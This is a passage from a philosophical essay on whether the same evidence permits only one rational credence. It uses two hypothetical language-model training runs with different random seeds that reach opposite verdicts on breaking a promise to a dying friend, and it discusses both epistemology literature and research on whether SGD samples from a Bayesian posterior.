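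On this view, runs A and B would have the same evidence until each judged the promise, and different evidence afterwards. A language model that reasons in writing takes its earlier words as input when it produces the next ones, so its judgment becomes new input. A model that answers with a single word and is then asked again from scratch has no record of its earlier judgment. Titelbaum and Kopec raise the possibility that people, too, sometimes fail to notice their own judgments, but they think the defence fails even if people always notice them.

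They first argue that a fact can rationally affect someone's belief only if it is relevant to the question, and that the believer's epistemic standards determine what is relevant. The defender must therefore show that every rationally permissible set of standards treats a person's own reasoning about H as relevant to H. If even two permissible sets don't, one can construct another Reasoning Room with people who use them. Those people would reach opposite conclusions, and the facts about their own reasoning could not explain why.

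Titelbaum and Kopec's stronger objection is that the defence would let a believer make a conclusion rational simply by misjudging the evidence for it, which they call evidential bootstrapping. Suppose that E supports "permissible" but run A misjudges it and concludes "wrong". A's verdict is rational only if E′ supports "wrong", but the only difference between E and E′ is A's mistake.

A further question is whether E′ supports the claim that E favours "wrong". If it does, a false claim has become rational for A to believe because A judged it to be true. If it doesn't, A's verdict is rational but rests on a judgment that A's own evidence doesn't support. Titelbaum and Kopec allow that a philosopher could defend either position, but they find both very awkward. They add that people normally cite their important evidence, and hardly anyone would cite her own judgment that her evidence supports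 a claim as evidence for that claim.

The defence also has a timing problem when we apply it to the runs. The fact that A reached a verdict is available only afterwards, so it can't have been among A's reasons for that verdict. When the models reached their verdicts, both had E, and if uniqueness is true, at least one of them misjudged what E supported.

But the finished models differ from the people in the Reasoning Room, who still have all of E. Suppose a detective has lost a case file but finds a note in her own handwriting that names the culprit. If she was usually right about such cases, the note is good evidence. It would have added very little while she still had the file, because she had based it on the file. A finished model is more like the detective without the file. Its inclination to call the act wrong may be all that remains of thousands of passages it can no longer reproduce,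 and it is hard to see why the model should ignore that inclination.

Two detectives could study the same file, write down opposite conclusions and then lose the file. Each could then rationally trust her own note, although uniqueness implies that at least one of them misjudged the file. In run A or run B, the parallel misjudgment would have happened during training, when there was no believer to be irrational, only a procedure that changed numbers. By the time there were believers, some of the evidence the runs had shared was no longer available to them.

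The models haven't lost all the evidence they were trained on. A capable model can usually set out the main arguments for and against keeping a promise to a dying friend, so it still has a good part of that evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec's objection stands for that part: a model can't make a verdict rational by misjudging arguments it still has.

### Is there anything left to forbid?

If a difference in verdict always makes a difference in evidence, two believers who disagree never have the same evidence. On the most extreme view, a person's evidence is simply her beliefs, so people with different beliefs have different evidence by definition. Greco and Hedden tentatively attribute this view to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. They remark that it makes the debate about uniqueness hard even to frame, because the debate depends on distinguishing evidence from belief.

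On some such accounts, uniqueness would still rule out some credences. Suppose that evidence includes facts about one's own reasoning. The evidence A has after its judgment may still permit only one rational credence in the claim that breaking the promise is wrong, and that credence may be 0.1 whatever A concluded. A's credence of 0.9 would then be irrational. But nobody could infer from two opposite verdicts alone that one of the believers had gone wrong.

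That inference is a large part of the appeal of uniqueness. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that many of its defenders want scientists with the same data to reach the same conclusion. But if every thought about the data counts as new evidence, two scientists no longer have the same evidence once one has a thought the other hasn't had. A defender who adopts this account to protect uniqueness gives up a main reason for wanting it.

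*Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* describes permissivism as a thesis about a single, static body of evidence. To test it, we need an account of evidence that allows two believers to have the same evidence and still disagree. The retention account allows this, and so does Williamson's as long as neither run knows its verdict. Neither account guarantees that real models ever have the same evidence, but A and B are invented, so we can stipulate that they retain the same facts, cases and arguments, know the same truths, and differ only in how they weigh this evidence. With that stipulation, permissivists and defenders of uniqueness really do disagree about the promise.

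The stipulation doesn't settle whether intuitions are evidence. If they are, both runs might be rational even though uniqueness is true.

| What counts as evidence | Do A and B differ? | What uniqueness then implies |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | No | At most one verdict is rational |
| The information that the finished model retains | Probably, on obscure details | If the information is the same, at most one verdict is rational; small differences could not justify both 0.9 and 0.1 |
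| The truths that the model knows (Williamson) | Probably, on obscure facts; on the verdict itself only if one run knows it | If they know the same truths, at most one verdict is rational; if one run knows its verdict, both models may be rational |
| How things seem to the model, including moral intuitions (Huemer) | Yes, if their intuitions differ | Both verdicts may be rational |
| Evidence that includes the model's own reasoning | Not before each model judges; yes afterwards, if it registers its judgment | Both verdicts may be rational afterwards, but at least one model misjudged the evidence they began with |
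| The model's own beliefs (the view Greco and Hedden attribute to Harman) | Yes, whenever their beliefs differ | Disagreement never shows that either model is irrational |

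## Why think the same evidence allows only one rational moral verdict?

Suppose the finished models from runs A and B have the same evidence about the promise. They retain the same facts, cases and arguments, they know the same truths, and their intuitions don't count as extra evidence. Run A's model still has credence 0.9 that breaking the promise is wrong, and run B's has 0.1. According to uniqueness, at least one of them is irrational. Defenders usually argue for uniqueness in general terms, with jurors or scientists in mind, so even a good argument for it may not apply to moral verdicts.

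### What each version rules out

Titelbaum and Kopec point out that philosophers use "uniqueness" for three theses. Propositional uniqueness holds that a body of evidence supports any given claim to one specific degree. Attitudinal uniqueness holds that the evidence justifies at most one credence in the claim, and personal uniqueness holds that anyone with that total evidence may rationally have at most one. White's thesis is the personal one. Its defenders often argue for it from the propositional thesis, but one can accept the propositional and attitudinal theses without accepting the personal one. It could then be rational to have a credence slightly different from the one the evidence supports. If the shared evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.67, for example, models with credences of 0.65 and 0.70 may both be rational.

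Permissivism also comes in several strengths, which Tokhadze (2022) distinguishes in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*. Extreme permissivists hold that some evidence allows a person to believe either a claim or its negation. Moderate permissivists hold that some evidence allows a person either to take a particular side or to suspend judgment. Credal permissivists hold that some evidence allows more than one credence, perhaps as close as 0.65 and 0.70. Tokhadze calls the credal view extremely popular and vastly more plausible than the extreme one, and defends "moderate uniqueness", the denial of extreme permissivism.

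Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 amount to belief and disbelief, so anyone who calls both runs rational is an extreme permissivist about the promise. Credences of 0.65 and 0.70 are much easier to defend together. If belief requires a credence above 0.7, both of those models suspend judgment. If it requires a credence above 0.68, the model at 0.70 believes that the act is wrong and the other suspends judgment, which a moderate permissivist can accept.

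| Thesis | Credences of 0.65 and 0.70 | Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal uniqueness | At most one is rational | At most one is rational |
| Attitudinal uniqueness, with some leeway for believers | Both may be rational | At most one is rational |
| Moderate uniqueness | Both may be rational | At most one is rational |
| Credal permissivism | Both may be rational | Undecided: it depends how far apart the permitted credences can be |
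| Extreme permissivism | Both may be rational | Both may be rational |

Both runs would be irrational if the shared evidence supported a credence of 0.5. According to Greco and Hedden, a defender of uniqueness can say that when considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power conflict, the one rational attitude is a spread of credences rather than a single number. If the evidence about the promise required a spread from 0.1 to 0.9, A and B would both be irrational because their credences are too precise. Greco and Hedden also suggest that exactly one attitude might be rational while nothing settles which one it is. Then nothing would settle whether A's verdict is irrational, but it would not follow that the verdict is rational.

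### White's argument from evidential support

White's 2014 argument against extreme permissivism has three premises, which Tokhadze sets out as follows, for a body of evidence E and a claim H:

1. If E supports H, then it does so necessarily.
2. E cannot support both H and the negation of H.
3. Necessarily, it is rational for someone to believe H if and only if her total evidence supports H.

It follows that if one believer is rational to believe H, no believer with the same total evidence is rational to believe the negation of H. Suppose A's model is rational to believe that breaking the promise is wrong. By the third premise, its evidence supports "wrong". By the first, the same evidence supports "wrong" for B's model too. By the second, that evidence doesn't also support "permissible". So, by the third premise again, B's model is not rational to believe that breaking the promise is permissible.

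The first premise can look plainly false, because a gas gauge that reads Full supports the conclusion that the tank is full unless the driver knows the gauge is stuck. White replies that the reading supports nothing by itself, and he finds it hard to make sense of the idea that the reading, together with everything the driver knows about the gauge, might have supported a different conclusion.

Most critics still attack this premise. Titelbaum and Kopec hold that evidence usually supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning, though at least one of them makes an exception for evidence that logically entails the claim or its negation. On their view, asking whether the evidence supports "wrong" without specifying a method is like asking whether a town lies to the left without specifying where the speaker is standing. The shared evidence could support "wrong" relative to A's method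 and "permissible" relative to B's. White could repeat his reply about the gauge and count each model's method as part of its background information. That would save the first premise, but A and B would then have different evidence, so the argument would no longer apply to them.

A defender of uniqueness can instead accept that what the evidence supports depends on the method used to weigh it, and insist that only one method is rational. White's premise then holds among rational believers, because they all use that method. But this reply assumes that only one method is rational, which permissivists deny.

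Titelbaum argues against uniqueness using a word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If this evidence supports "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue", the category "green" must be special in some way. Titelbaum argues that experience can't show us which categories are special, because we need to know that before we can tell what our experience supports. So defenders of uniqueness must say either that people can't tell what their evidence supports, or that people can identify the special categories by reflection alone. He would rather give up uniqueness than accept either.

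A moral version is easy to construct. Suppose nearly all the broken promises that the corpus condemns were made to people who were still alive. The condemnations then fit the rules "breaking a promise is wrong" and "breaking a promise to a living person is wrong" equally well. A's model extends the pattern to the dead friend and B's model doesn't. Using the category "promise to a living person" is harder to dismiss as irrational than using "grue", which is a silly category, because a dead friend can no longer feel betrayed and this might matter morally.

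Tokhadze avoids the dispute over White's first premise by using a weaker one about likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true. According to Tokhadze, whether the evidence is more probable if a claim is true than if it is false doesn't depend on who is assessing it. People can still start with different credences, but the same new evidence can't rationally make one person more confident of a claim and another less confident.

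Suppose both models were undecided before the last of their shared evidence came in, with A giving a probability of 0.6 that the act is wrong and B giving 0.4. To reach 0.9, A must treat this evidence as six times as probable if the act is wrong as if it is permissible, which raises its odds from 1.5 to 9. To reach 0.1, B must treat the same evidence as six times as probable if the act is permissible as if it is wrong, which lowers its odds from two-thirds to one-ninth. If Tokhadze is right, at most one of the models is rational.

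The argument doesn't apply if the models were far apart to begin with. Let both treat the evidence as three times as probable if the act is wrong. A model that started at 0.75 would end at 0.9, and one that started at about 0.04 would end at 0.1. Both became more confident that the act is wrong, as Tokhadze's premise requires, and they still disagree as sharply as before. (Whether a model's initial weights amount to a starting credence is a separate question.)

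Tokhadze's premise is also less secure in ethics than in a criminal trial. We have a fair idea of how likely we would be to find a suspect's fingerprints if he were innocent. We find it much harder to estimate how likely most writers in the corpus would be to condemn the broken promise if breaking it were permissible. That depends on how reliably people judge right and wrong, and A and B may disagree about that too.

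White allows that it may be rational to believe some claims without evidence. If basic moral principles are among them, his argument can't settle a disagreement about those principles, because his third premise makes rational belief depend on evidence. The verdict on the promise isn't basic, because it rests partly on facts, such as what the friend wanted and what the medical care would achieve. But two models could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much a promise to the dead should count against the needs of the living, and it is unclear what evidence would bear on that. So a defender of uniqueness needs a further reason to think only one answer is rational.

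### What the word "irrational" is for

Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, start from the fact that people constantly criticise each other's beliefs as irrational. They assume this practice serves some purpose and argue that the best account of that purpose requires uniqueness.

We call some beliefs irrational partly because we depend on what other people tell us and want their beliefs to be true. But we also criticise some people whose beliefs are reliably true. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant who has no idea that he has a reliable power, and many people would call the clairvoyant's beliefs irrational. Dogramaci and Horowitz suggest that by pressing everyone to follow the same reliable rules, we make it safe to take each other's word. If all rational people follow the same rules, a rational speaker believes what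 the listener would have believed with the speaker's evidence. They call such a speaker an "epistemic surrogate". The listener doesn't have to check the speaker's track record, which might take longer than finding out the answer herself. People can also divide up the work of reasoning, as we do when we accept Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without following it ourselves. If permissivism is true, and the same evidence allows more than one rational conclusion, a rational speaker may have drawn one that the listener would have rejected.

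Suppose someone asks one of the two models for advice about the promise. She can't read the whole corpus, so she relies on the model to draw the conclusion she would have drawn from it. If uniqueness is true, and she is rational and knows that the model is too, she can safely rely on it. But if A's and B's models are both rational despite their opposite verdicts, her advice depends on which one she asks, and knowing that it is rational doesn't tell her whether she would have agreed with it. Knowing that a model is rational is therefore much more useful if uniqueness is true. She would still have to find out that the model is rational, though, and there is no agreed test for that in moral matters.

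Dogramaci and Horowitz consider the objection that nobody could know that the evidence requires an exact credence, such as 0.53629. They reply that permissivists have the same problem with the edges of whatever range they allow. They also suggest a method for finding the rational response, which is to work out what you would believe if you had the evidence. This method leads to agreement only among reasoners who already respond alike, so it doesn't help with A and B. A would conclude that the rational credence is 0.9, and B would conclude that it is 0.1.

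A permissivist could also trust only the people who share her standards and still call some outsiders rational. Dogramaci and Horowitz object that she would then have to keep track of both who is rational and who is trustworthy, and would have no reason to care whether outsiders are rational. But she might have a reason to care, because the developer of B's model can try to correct a mistake in its reasoning, whereas there may be nothing to correct if the model made no mistake and merely weighs promises differently.

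Greco and Hedden argue that permissivism leads to a contradiction. They hold that if you judge someone's belief rational, and don't think you have relevant evidence that she lacks, you should adopt the belief yourself. Anyone who judged both runs rational would then have to adopt credences of 0.9 and 0.1 at once.

Meacham, in *Deference and Uniqueness*, objects that this principle obliges people to believe whatever they think is permissible. The same rule for actions would be absurd. If you have to bet on a fair coin at even odds, you may pick either side, but you don't have to pick both. Thorstad, in *Permissive metaepistemology*, gives the example of a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning men. She may save either, but it doesn't follow that she must save both. Meacham and Thorstad accept that we should adopt a belief if we judge that rationality requires it. A permissivist thinks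 that rationality requires neither 0.9 nor 0.1, so the contradiction disappears.

This reply doesn't answer the complaint that permissivism makes "rational" a less useful word. Thorstad responds to it by arguing that uniform methods have a drawback. Science and public policy usually have plenty of people to work on a problem, and each additional person who thinks like the rest helps less. A community whose members use somewhat different methods may discover more, and Thorstad thinks this can make up for the extra difficulty of relying on each other's word. But he agrees that people couldn't rely much on each other's testimony if their standards were radically different. His defence therefore works better for small differences between runs than for a gap between 0.9 and 0.1.

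A developer can also easily get uniform verdicts from models without relying on rationality, by giving every user a copy of run A's model. If its verdict is mistaken, every user will get the same mistake.

In a parallel argument about planning, Greco and Hedden suggest that someone who judges a belief rational on certain evidence is thereby planning to hold it if she gets that evidence. A person who calls both verdicts rational would then have incompatible plans. Under a weaker rule, she would only have to avoid ruling out either verdict. Greco and Hedden give the example of Phil, a paleontologist who thinks volcanoes and an asteroid together killed the dinosaurs, but also thinks it rational to blame the asteroid alone. The weaker rule would stop Phil from firmly planning to keep his own theory, though permissivists would want to let him. Thorstad thinks leaving both options open until the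 evidence arrives isn't so bad, and adds that most permissivists will reject even the weaker rule. Greco and Hedden also argue that it would be self-defeating not to mind if a pill changed one's belief without new evidence.

Greco and Hedden consider the objection that these arguments might also seem to show that only one choice of ice cream is rational. They reply that beliefs are judged by whether they are true, and truth is the same for everyone, while a preference may be correct only relative to a person's tastes. That may be why we defer to other people's rational beliefs but not to their rational preferences. So whether the arguments apply to moral verdicts depends on whether moral truth is the same for everyone. If it is, the verdict on the promise is like a belief about the dinosaurs. If it depends on the values of the person judging, the verdict is closer to a preference, and we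 have no reason to expect all rational judges to agree.

### Could reflection alone settle the matter?

Many philosophers think we can know basic moral truths a priori, meaning by reflection and without evidence from experience, much as we know that seven is prime. If they are right, everyone who reasoned ideally about a full description of the promise would reach the same verdict, whatever corpus they had read.

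Titelbaum rejects uniqueness about evidence, but "Rationality's Fixed Point" (2015) argues for a similar view about what rationality requires. He starts from what looks like a mere requirement of coherence, that people not hold beliefs they think they ought not to hold. Suppose a woman's situation requires her to believe that it will rain, but she mistakenly thinks that it forbids this belief. If she believes that it will rain, she goes against her own judgment. If she doesn't, she lacks a belief that her situation requires. She is irrational either way, so she can be rational only if she doesn't make the mistake. Greco and Hedden note that an apparent requirement of coherence may therefore oblige people to hold particular beliefs.

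To extend this argument to moral truths, one would have to show that a moral mistake is itself a failure of reason. If B's model wrongly judges that breaking the promise is permissible, it isn't thereby going against any of its own judgments. Kant and his followers have tried to show that moral mistakes are failures of reason, but many other philosophers doubt that this can work.

If ideal reflection does settle the question, an ideal moral reasoner would presumably be certain of the answer, just as a mathematician who has followed a proof with perfect care should be certain of the result. A's 0.9 and B's 0.1 therefore both fall short of the ideal. If either is rational, it is by a looser standard for reasoners who can't complete the reflection, and that standard may permit both. Meacham mentions in passing that some a priori claims may be so elusive that it is always permissible to believe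 either the claim or its negation. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

In practice, moral philosophers rarely have anything like a proof. They usually start with judgments about particular cases and some general principles, find that these conflict, and revise either until everything fits together. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Suppose a reasoner begins with three convictions:

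- It is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend.
- It is wrong to leave sick strangers untreated in order to pay for a memorial.
- There is always something a person can do that isn't wrong.

These convictions can't all be true of the person who holds the friend's savings. A's model gives up the second and B's gives up the first. Another reasoner might give up the third and conclude that the person does wrong whatever she chooses. Each ends with convictions that fit together. If a reasoner gives up whichever conviction it holds least firmly, a slight difference at the start can determine which convictions it ends with. The single weight was similar, since its final value depended on which side of the hump it started on.

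Greco and Hedden can accept all this, because they distinguish coherence from reasonableness. Someone who disregards a strong forecast of rain and expects a clear day may be perfectly coherent, but she is unreasonable. They admit that uniqueness is false if "rational" means only "coherent", but say that the debate is about what is reasonable. So a defender of uniqueness can agree that reflection may lead to several different views and still hold that only one of them is reasonable.

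The philosopher Sharon Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics" make it harder to maintain that the same evidence allows only one rational moral verdict. These imagined people have bizarre or monstrous values but have made no mistake of logic or fact. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and has thought this through completely. Most of us feel that he has missed something, but if he has reasoned perfectly from his own values, it is hard to say what more reflection would have shown him. On Street's view, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, so Caligula hasn't overlooked any reason. Her critics reply that the example shows good moral reasoning takes more than coherence.

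Street's view would protect both runs from criticism, but it would also protect a model that approved of cruelty. Someone who wants to defend A and B without defending Caligula has to say that some starting points are unreasonable but more than one is reasonable. In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec quote the philosopher Patrick Suppes on a similar case, in which a man has bought grapes from the same shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones. Suppes thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to start with a probability of two-thirds that the next grapes are rotten, but he isn't prepared to say which probability would be best. Suppes can rule out some starting points without ruling out all but one.

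This position may still not satisfy someone who has to decide what to do with the savings. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* points out that people in a philosophical dispute often want to know which view is true, as well as whether their opponents have reasoned correctly.

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Thomas Kelly has suggested a source of permissive cases that doesn't depend on strange values. William James observed that we have two goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. A person who cares mostly about avoiding error will suspend judgment where a bolder person forms a belief. If both ways of balancing the goals are reasonable, both responses to the same evidence may be too. Kopec rejects uniqueness for a similar reason. He thinks that rational beliefs are those that best serve a person's epistemic goals,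 and that people may have different goals.

Suppose believing a truth is worth 1, suspending judgment is worth 0, and believing a falsehood is worth −c, where c is larger the more the believer fears error. If the evidence supports credence p in a claim, believing it has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c. When p is 0.65, this value is 0.30 if c is 1, so she should believe the claim, and −0.40 if c is 3, so she should suspend judgment. That makes the promise a permissive case of the moderate kind. But no value of c would make it best to believe the negation. Believing the negation has an expected value of (1 − p) − pc, which is lower than the value of believing the claim by (2p − 1)(1 + c). This gap is positive whenever p is above 0.5.

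So the difference that Kelly describes could explain why one model answers "wrong" and another declines to answer but, on this simple account, not why one answers "wrong" and the other "permissible". It also affects only whether the models form a belief, not their credences, whereas A and B differ in credence.

Dogramaci and Horowitz have a more general reply to Kelly. They think that to call someone's belief rational is to be ready to take her word for it, which you would do only if you were willing to balance the two goals as she does. So if you call two different balances rational, you must be willing to adopt either of them yourself. Many permissivists reject that conclusion, because they accept that two people can rationally respond differently to the same evidence but deny that one person could rationally respond in either way. A defender of the runs needs only the claim about two believers,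 and can answer this reply by denying, as Meacham and Thorstad do, that judging a belief rational always means being ready to adopt it.

### How wide is the range?

Most permissivists don't think every case is permissive. Forrester (2023) argues in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* that they must explain why some cases are permissive and others aren't. They must also explain the limits within each permissive case, such as why evidence that allows any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 forbids one slightly higher. Permissivists often say that evidence can be too sparse or imprecise to fix a single credence. Forrester replies that the same evidence would have to be precise enough to fix two sharp limits.

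The problem is worse for the promise. Forrester assumes that if two credences are permissible, so is every credence between them. A permissivist who accepts both 0.9 and 0.1 must then accept 0.5, 0.3 and every other credence in between. The shared evidence would rule out only near-certainty in either direction, and it is hard to imagine evidence that rules out a credence of 0.95 but permits both 0.9 and 0.1.

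A related argument by Horowitz, which Thorstad discusses, concerns accuracy. Let the penalty for a credence be the square of its distance from the truth. Given the 0.9 credence of A's model, the expected penalty for that credence is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The expected penalty is 0.73 for B's credence of 0.1 and about 0.093 for a credence of 0.95. If rationality permits everything from 0.1 to 0.9 and nothing beyond, A's model should expect the forbidden 0.95 to be far more accurate than the permitted 0.1. It is then unclear why anyone should want to be rational. If uniqueness is true, a person who knows that she is rational can answer that she expects the rational credences to be the most accurate.

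Thorstad replies that this last answer is close to empty. If any property singles out one set of credences, even a silly property such as having appeared in yesterday's newspaper, someone who holds those credences will expect them to be the most accurate. That is no reason to form beliefs from the newspaper. He adds that a person who isn't certain of her own rationality can say only that she expects her own credences to be the most accurate, not the rational ones, since those may not be hers.

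A permissivist can answer Forrester by denying that the evidence fixes a range. Titelbaum and Kopec defend the view that the evidence and a method of reasoning together fix the rational response. If one rational method leads to a credence of 0.9 and another to 0.1, a credence of 0.5 is permissible only if some rational method leads to it. Forrester could then ask which methods are rational and why. The case for the two runs would depend on whether a seed can give a model a rational method of its own.

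## Can random initial weights give each run its own standards?

A popular form of permissivism traces rational disagreement to differences in epistemic standards. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) treats a person's standards as a function that takes a body of evidence and returns an attitude. The person must also regard the function as a good guide to the truth. Roughly, she must expect it to leave her confident of truths and doubtful of falsehoods. Schoenfield thinks rationality permits several such functions, though not all of them. If A's and B's models had different rational standards, they could rationally reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

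Schoenfield answers White much as Titelbaum and Kopec do, by making evidential support relative to a set of standards. She pictures a separate dial for each permissible set, showing how confident the evidence entitles someone with those standards to be. The dials all point the same way on some questions and in different directions on others.

Schoenfield's case for more than one dial starts from how coarse our rational abilities seem. If uniqueness is true, there is an exact number of black ravens that a person must see before she can rationally believe that all ravens are black. Rational people can follow arguments, do calculations and recognise that something counts for or against a theory, but Schoenfield doubts that anyone could use these abilities to work out that the number is, say, 28. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked for principles that would settle such numbers, and she thinks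 his project failed.

This argument supports small differences in belief better than large ones. If one person needs to see 20 black ravens to believe that all ravens are black and another needs 40, then after 30 the first believes it and the second suspends judgment. It doesn't follow that anyone could rationally conclude from those 30 birds that some ravens aren't black.

### Opposite conclusions from the same starting credence

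Titelbaum and Kopec describe a mathematical version of the view, subjective Bayesianism. It represents a person's standards by a hypothetical prior, a probability function that fixes how she would respond to any evidence. Her credence in a claim is the probability this function gives it, conditional on all her evidence. Evidence supports a claim for her if it raises that probability. Objective Bayesians think only one hypothetical prior is rational, which implies uniqueness. Subjective Bayesians accept several, so the same evidence can support a claim for one rational person and count against it for another.

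The promise example shows how far apart two runs with different priors can end up. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. To conditionalize, a believer multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose both runs' priors give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that breaking the promise is wrong, so the odds are 1. By A's standards the corpus is nine times as likely if the claim is true, and by B's it is nine times as likely if the claim is false. A's odds rise to 9 and B's fall to 1/9, so although both runs start with the same odds and conditionalize correctly on the same text, A ends with a credence of 0.9 in the claim and B with 0.1.

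Such standards needn't be bizarre. Suppose the corpus contains accounts by people who felt guilty after breaking a promise to the dead, and also arguments that the needs of the living come first. On both runs' standards, the guilt is some evidence that breaking the promise is wrong, and the arguments are some evidence that it is permissible. On A's standards, guilt is a good guide to wrongdoing, so it multiplies the odds of wrongness by 18. The arguments only halve those odds, on the assumption that clever people can argue for almost anything. On B's standards, the guilt only doubles the odds, on the assumption that grieving people feel guilty whatever they do, but the arguments are hard to answer and divide the odds by 18. The overall likelihood ratios are 9 for A and 1/9 for B.

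A permissivist can use this to answer Tokhadze, who holds that the same evidence can't rationally make one person more confident of a claim and another less confident. A and B agree about which side the guilt supports and which side the arguments support, and disagree only about how strongly. If that disagreement can be rational, the evidence as a whole can rationally raise A's credence and lower B's. Tokhadze would have to say that at least one of them gives the guilt or the arguments an irrational weight.

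More evidence of the same kind would drive A and B further apart, because they disagree about how strongly it counts. A second corpus, independent of the first and just like it, would take A's odds to 81 and B's to 1/81, which are credences of about 0.988 and 0.012. Subjective Bayesians often point out that people with different priors tend to agree eventually if they keep getting the same evidence, but this is true of people who agree about how strongly the evidence counts. Titelbaum and Kopec also quote the philosopher John Earman's complaint that long-run agreement is irrelevant to explaining why people agree now about what the present evidence shows.

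### Initial weights as a prior

A run's initial weights are not a hypothetical prior, although both come before any evidence. A's hypothetical prior would have to include one probability for the corpus if breaking the promise is wrong and another if it is permissible, and a network of random numbers contains neither. An untrained model gives almost the same probability to every token, so its answers about promises would be gibberish, and no single credence would account for them.

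Perhaps the seed supplies standards only when combined with the training method. Schoenfield asks for a function from evidence to attitudes, and a fixed seed and training method define one. We could train on any corpus, starting from the same random numbers each time, and record the finished model's credence. A's function maps the actual corpus to a credence of 0.9, and B's maps it to 0.1.

However, a function of this sort would probably be erratic. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one initial weight by the smallest possible amount altered a network's final answers about as much as a new seed did. Adding one soup recipe to the corpus would presumably disturb training at least as much as that weight change. If a new seed can move the verdict on the promise from 0.9 to 0.1, a soup recipe probably can too, though nobody has tested this. Schoenfield suggests that rational standards conform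 to general principles about which kinds of consideration support which kinds of hypothesis, and no sensible principle would make the verdict on the promise depend on a soup recipe.

If a network's standards came from its initial weights, networks that shared those weights should agree much more often than networks that didn't. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, they hardly agreed more often at all.

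### The prior that both runs share

A set of initial weights is a single point, so it isn't a prior, which spreads probability over many possibilities. But the developer drew A's and B's initial weights by the same rule and gave both runs the same architecture, or arrangement of layers and connections. Together, these determine how likely a random network is to compute any given function from inputs to outputs. *Neural Redshift* (2024) draws on earlier work that treats these probabilities as a prior over functions. It adds that each architecture tends towards functions of a particular complexity, and that networks do well on new data when this complexity matches the task.

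One could conditionalize such a prior on training data by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. The remaining networks are a sample from the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence. If ten networks in every billion remain, and seven of those ten call the broken promise wrong, the posterior probability of "wrong" is 0.7. All the remaining networks fit the data equally well, so this proportion depends only on how common each kind of network was in the prior.

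Real training reduces error in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), instead of guessing. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD still arrives at each function about as often as guessing would. In their main experiment, they trained a million networks from random starting points to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They identified each network's function by the labels it gave to 100 further images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions. They then compared how often each function turned up with its frequency in a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

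For the functions that came up most often, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, even though these functions were many orders of magnitude more probable than the average one. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the posterior mostly determines which functions SGD finds, and that the details of training have a smaller effect.

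If this is true of runs A and B, the seed doesn't give either run its own standards. They have the same prior and evidence, and the seed determines only which function each run draws from their shared posterior.

Later work has given this picture mixed support. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, actually did the guessing, which is practical only with very little training data. They trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and used guessing and SGD to collect 2,000 networks each that classified all 16 correctly. The guessed networks classified about 83% of new images correctly. The SGD networks reached about 84% when they started from badly scaled weights, a choice that had led earlier researchers to think the two methods were much alike, but 96.3% from a standard start. SGD is therefore biased toward some of the networks that fit the data,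 so it doesn't sample fairly from the posterior. Peleg and Hein also object that the approximation in the 2020 study requires infinitely wide networks.

The gap may shrink as the data grow. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate how accurate a typical fitting network is without finding one by luck. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, their basic network reached 55.9% accuracy after SGD, against 28.5% for a typical random network that fitted the same images. With 600 images, the figures were 81.7% and 75.0%. They also found that the fitting networks' accuracies fall within a narrower range as the data increase. But their networks were small, and each weight could only be 1 or −1. Even if the two methods are similarly accurate, they may not give a particular answer to a question equally often,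 which is what matters for the promise.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. They find a weaker claim more realistic, that the probability of training ending in a given region of good solutions is proportional to the region's share of the prior. Neither claim can feasibly be tested on a language model by drawing random weights until some match a trained model, because the chance of a match is too small. For one small language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of random weights closely matching its behaviour is one in a number with 360 million zeros.

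*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) is more pessimistic. It derives a formula for where SGD settles and finds that SGD ends up in a one-dimensional slice of the possible weights, whereas the Bayesian posterior covers all of them. It concludes that using SGD to approximate the posterior is likely to fail. But many different weights compute the same function, so SGD and Bayesian sampling might still find any given function about equally often. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) take a middle position in *Almost Bayesian*, arguing that, with reasonable settings, SGD late in training behaves like a sampler from a tempered posterior, in which the evidence counts for more or less than usual, but only within the regions the run can reach. The initial weights could then still matter by determining which regions those are.

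Mingard, Peleg, Pakman and their colleagues all studied networks that fitted their training data perfectly, but a language model trains on far too much text to fit it perfectly. The shared posterior is therefore a rough idealisation of runs A and B, though it still describes them better than treating each set of random numbers as its own prior.

### What the shared standards support

If the idealisation is exact and the shared posterior gives the answer "wrong" a probability of 0.7, seven runs in ten will produce a model that answers "wrong" and three in ten will produce one that answers "permissible". Two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so a pair like A and B would be common.

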